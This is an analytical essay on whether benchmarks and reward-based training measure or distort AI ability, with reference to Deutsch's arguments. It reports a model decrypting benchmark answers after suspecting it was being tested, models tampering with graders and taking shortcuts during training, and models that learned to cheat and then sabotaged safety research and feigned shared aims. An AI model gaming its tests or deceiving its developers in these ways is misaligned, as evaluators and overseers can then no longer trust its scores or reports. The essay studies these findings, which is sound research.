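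Removing the answers from the training data is not always enough to keep a test valid. In a test of web research called BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made hundreds of searches in twelve languages for one answer without success. It then considered whether it was taking a benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026). The model's score would not have measured its ability to do the research, though finding and decrypting the answers took considerable skill.

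Contamination is also not the main reason benchmarks stop being useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half no longer distinguished well between models. Benchmarks with private test data did not last longer, but those that experts put together did. If leaked answers caused most of the rise in scores, keeping the data private should have made benchmarks last longer.

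### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's image leaderboard.

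To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

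Preparing for the leaderboard had a larger effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. This is close to the case in the worked example where preparation raises scores without raising ability, although the model did get better at answering the kind of request that Arena users make.

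Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and disclosed this. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Meta had to choose a version somehow, and choosing by users' votes was reasonable, but it was wrong to publish the winning score as if it came from a single attempt.

### When the grader supplies the training signal

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several answers cannot produce anything the original model would never have written. It also limits how far this choice can shift the model's behaviour. For *n* answers, the shift is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. That is about 3.6 for a hundred answers and only 5.9 for a thousand. If a model uses some trick once in a million answers, picking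 the best of a hundred will produce it about once in ten thousand tries.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the grader's scores, has no such limit. If a trick earns a high score even once, the model becomes more likely to use it again. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing the task the grader was meant to check. For example, a model may interfere with a program's tests instead of making the program work.

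*Signed RL Environments* (2026) cites studies from 2025 in which leading models tampered with scoring code or got round the tests during training. It also cites a 2026 benchmark in which 13 models could take shortcuts, such as skipping a step they were supposed to verify. Depending on the model, they did so in 0 to 13.9 per cent of cases. Because the benchmark was designed to offer shortcuts, these figures do not show how often models cheat in ordinary work. But one model never took a shortcut, which is some evidence that modern training does not inevitably lead to cheating.

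Developers try to improve the grader. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking each solution in a separate environment that the model could not have altered, and deleting later versions of the software that might reveal the answer. A second model inspected every solution that passed, and any it judged to be a successful hack received no reward. This second model is also a grader, so the model being trained might learn to fool it. As a safeguard, *Signed RL Environments* proposes running a set of known cheats through each new grader and requiring it to give them all zero.

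### How cheating spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks could change how a model behaved on other tasks. Some of their models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share their developers' aims, though nobody had trained them to do so. When the researchers told models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated on the coding tasks but did not develop the other misconduct.

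Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main parts of this experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse in unrelated simulations, including one where it could frame a colleague for its own advantage. Its behaviour did not get worse in runs where it never learned to cheat.

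Telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case reduced its other misconduct to about the level of models that had never cheated. A plausible explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad traits, so training a model to cheat also strengthens those traits. Permission weakens that link, just as we don't conclude that a friend is a liar because she bluffs at poker.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once they had learned to cheat, they behaved worse than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. What the models said about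 their values therefore poorly predicted how further training would affect them.

Changing the instructions may not reliably solve the problem. Golechha and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, saw no measurable benefit in the models they tried. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it. When developers can find the loopholes in the grader, closing them is a more direct solution.

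### Is this the harm that Deutsch expects?

Deutsch expects rewards to narrow what a thinker can consider until it cannot imagine doing otherwise, as happened to his prehistoric adults, who conformed too much. Models that cheat on tests do not fit this description very well. They depart from their developers' intentions, and in these experiments their later misconduct was broader than anything in the training, which made them harder to trust.

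The experiments are closer to Deutsch's warning about having decisions "dominated" by external rewards. The developers wanted working programs but rewarded passing tests, and the models learned to do what earned the reward. This was counterproductive, but the harm came from the gap between the reward and the task. Training by reward did much less damage when the models could not pass the test by cheating, or when the instructions changed what cheating meant. Deutsch's argument, by contrast, implies that external rewards would harm a thinker even if they had no loopholes.

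In the same essay, Deutsch also predicts that creativity "forced into a monomaniacal channel" becomes worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. A system could pass every test honestly and still have this weakness. To look for it, researchers would need to compare systems that behave identically but learned in different ways.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small neural network that received the position of a point and returned its colour. A visitor chose one or more of fifteen images as parents, and the program produced altered versions of them. There was no set target, so if an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could decide to pursue the teapot.

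One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues copied the structure of the network that drew it and gave the copy random connections. They then trained the copy to reproduce the skull exactly, using gradient descent, the usual method in AI, which repeatedly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. The two networks' images look the same.

The networks were very different inside. The researchers could draw each neuron's response at every point as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right sides of the skull came mostly from one shared calculation, so symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers. The trained network produced the two sides through separate calculations, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing a single connection in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while every such change in the trained network produced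 a meaningless distortion.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one idea in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that the same faults could make a large model worse at creating, learning new things and dealing with unfamiliar cases. This is very close to Deutsch's prediction. No ordinary test would reveal the difference between the two networks, because they give the same output for every input.

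However, the networks were tiny. Each had about twelve layers and could draw only one picture. The researchers examined three images in depth, including the skull, and call the setting a toy. They also give examples from larger models. In one, the language model GPT-3 added up some pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. It may have calculated differently for objects and animals. Three attempts with a model from 2020 are weak evidence about today's models, and the researchers accept that such errors become rarer as models grow. They correctly reply that better behaviour does not prove better organisation, but this does not show that the problem persists.

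The bred and trained networks also differed in more than whether they had a target. The bred network started small and gained neurons over many generations, while the trained one had its full structure from the start. Visitors may also have favoured networks that happened to be well organised, since these would produce recognisable variations instead of blobs. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that breeding is a better method, and they leave open whether gradient descent would work differently without a single fixed target. Isolating the effect of the target would require breeding networks in the same way towards a picture chosen in advance.

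Visitors to Picbreeder judged every image and chose which networks would reproduce, so the networks were tested throughout their development. Like novelty search, Picbreeder provides evidence about fixed objectives and does not support a ban on testing. The judges do not have to be human. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images, and also bred a network that draws a skull. That network was much less fractured than one trained to a target, though its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth.

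### What checkable rewards have achieved

An unusually clear trial, reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, suggests that training towards a fixed criterion does not always narrow a model. DeepSeek rewarded a language model only for using the right format and reaching correct answers, which a program could check. The model's success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. It also learned to reason at greater length and to go back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it worked examples of long reasoning. However, its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages, because the reward did not depend on readability. DeepSeek corrected this with further training.

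Developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning on such tasks, and the results in mathematics have become far more impressive. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 preprints, produced by an internal model, about progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Huxiu reports that a few weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had acknowledged that AI models had solved important problems in several areas. These results, along with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the other discoveries of that autumn, make it very hard to argue that training with tests produces only skill at passing tests.

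It is less clear how much of this success is due to checkable rewards, because the same models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have needed both. Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model has almost no way to get a false one accepted. No program can check a historical explanation or a company's plan in the same way.

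The medallists also warned that companies were harming mathematical research by using open problems to measure their models, because good problems are a limited resource that mathematicians need to develop new ideas. Campbell's law predicts this kind of damage. The damage is to the field the problems come from, and it could happen even if testing improved the models.

Higher scores can also hide a loss of variety. Yang Yue and others at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models trained on checkable rewards solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. Training had apparently made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, while some rarer solutions disappeared. This is the closest thing to Deutsch's narrowing that anyone has measured in language models. But researchers at Nvidia soon reported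 that longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions that the original model never found, however many attempts it had. The narrowing may therefore result from how developers train a model with rewards, and not from the use of rewards itself.

### Could the answer still be that this is not AGI?

Deutsch can accept all these achievements, since he holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He wrote in 2019 that adding more and more predetermined functions to an AI will not make it general. On this view, a system that proves theorems in every branch of mathematics is a remarkable AI but may be no closer to AGI than a chess engine.

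This reply is weaker for language models than for chess engines, because nobody specified most of what language models can do. But it does imply that a system trained on tests should do well whenever somebody has decided what counts as success, and badly when it has to find a better aim than the one it was given.

Suppose a system trained on tests throughout its development replaced the question it was given with a better one, and explained something nobody had thought to ask about. If other researchers adopted its explanation, that would count heavily against the reply. They would first have to confirm from the system's records that nobody had asked it to change the question, rewarded it for doing so, or picked this departure from a great many uninteresting ones.

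Developers could also look for a trend without waiting for such a case, by giving several copies of one model different amounts of training on checkable rewards and setting them all the same research problems, some of them badly posed. Experts who did not know which copy was which would judge how often each one found a better question and said something illuminating about it. If the copies with the most training did this least often, Deutsch would have evidence that testing leads away from thinking, even if none of them was close to being an AGI. If they did it most often, he would need to explain why a method that he says leads away from thinking produced more of what he regards as the most important part of thinking.
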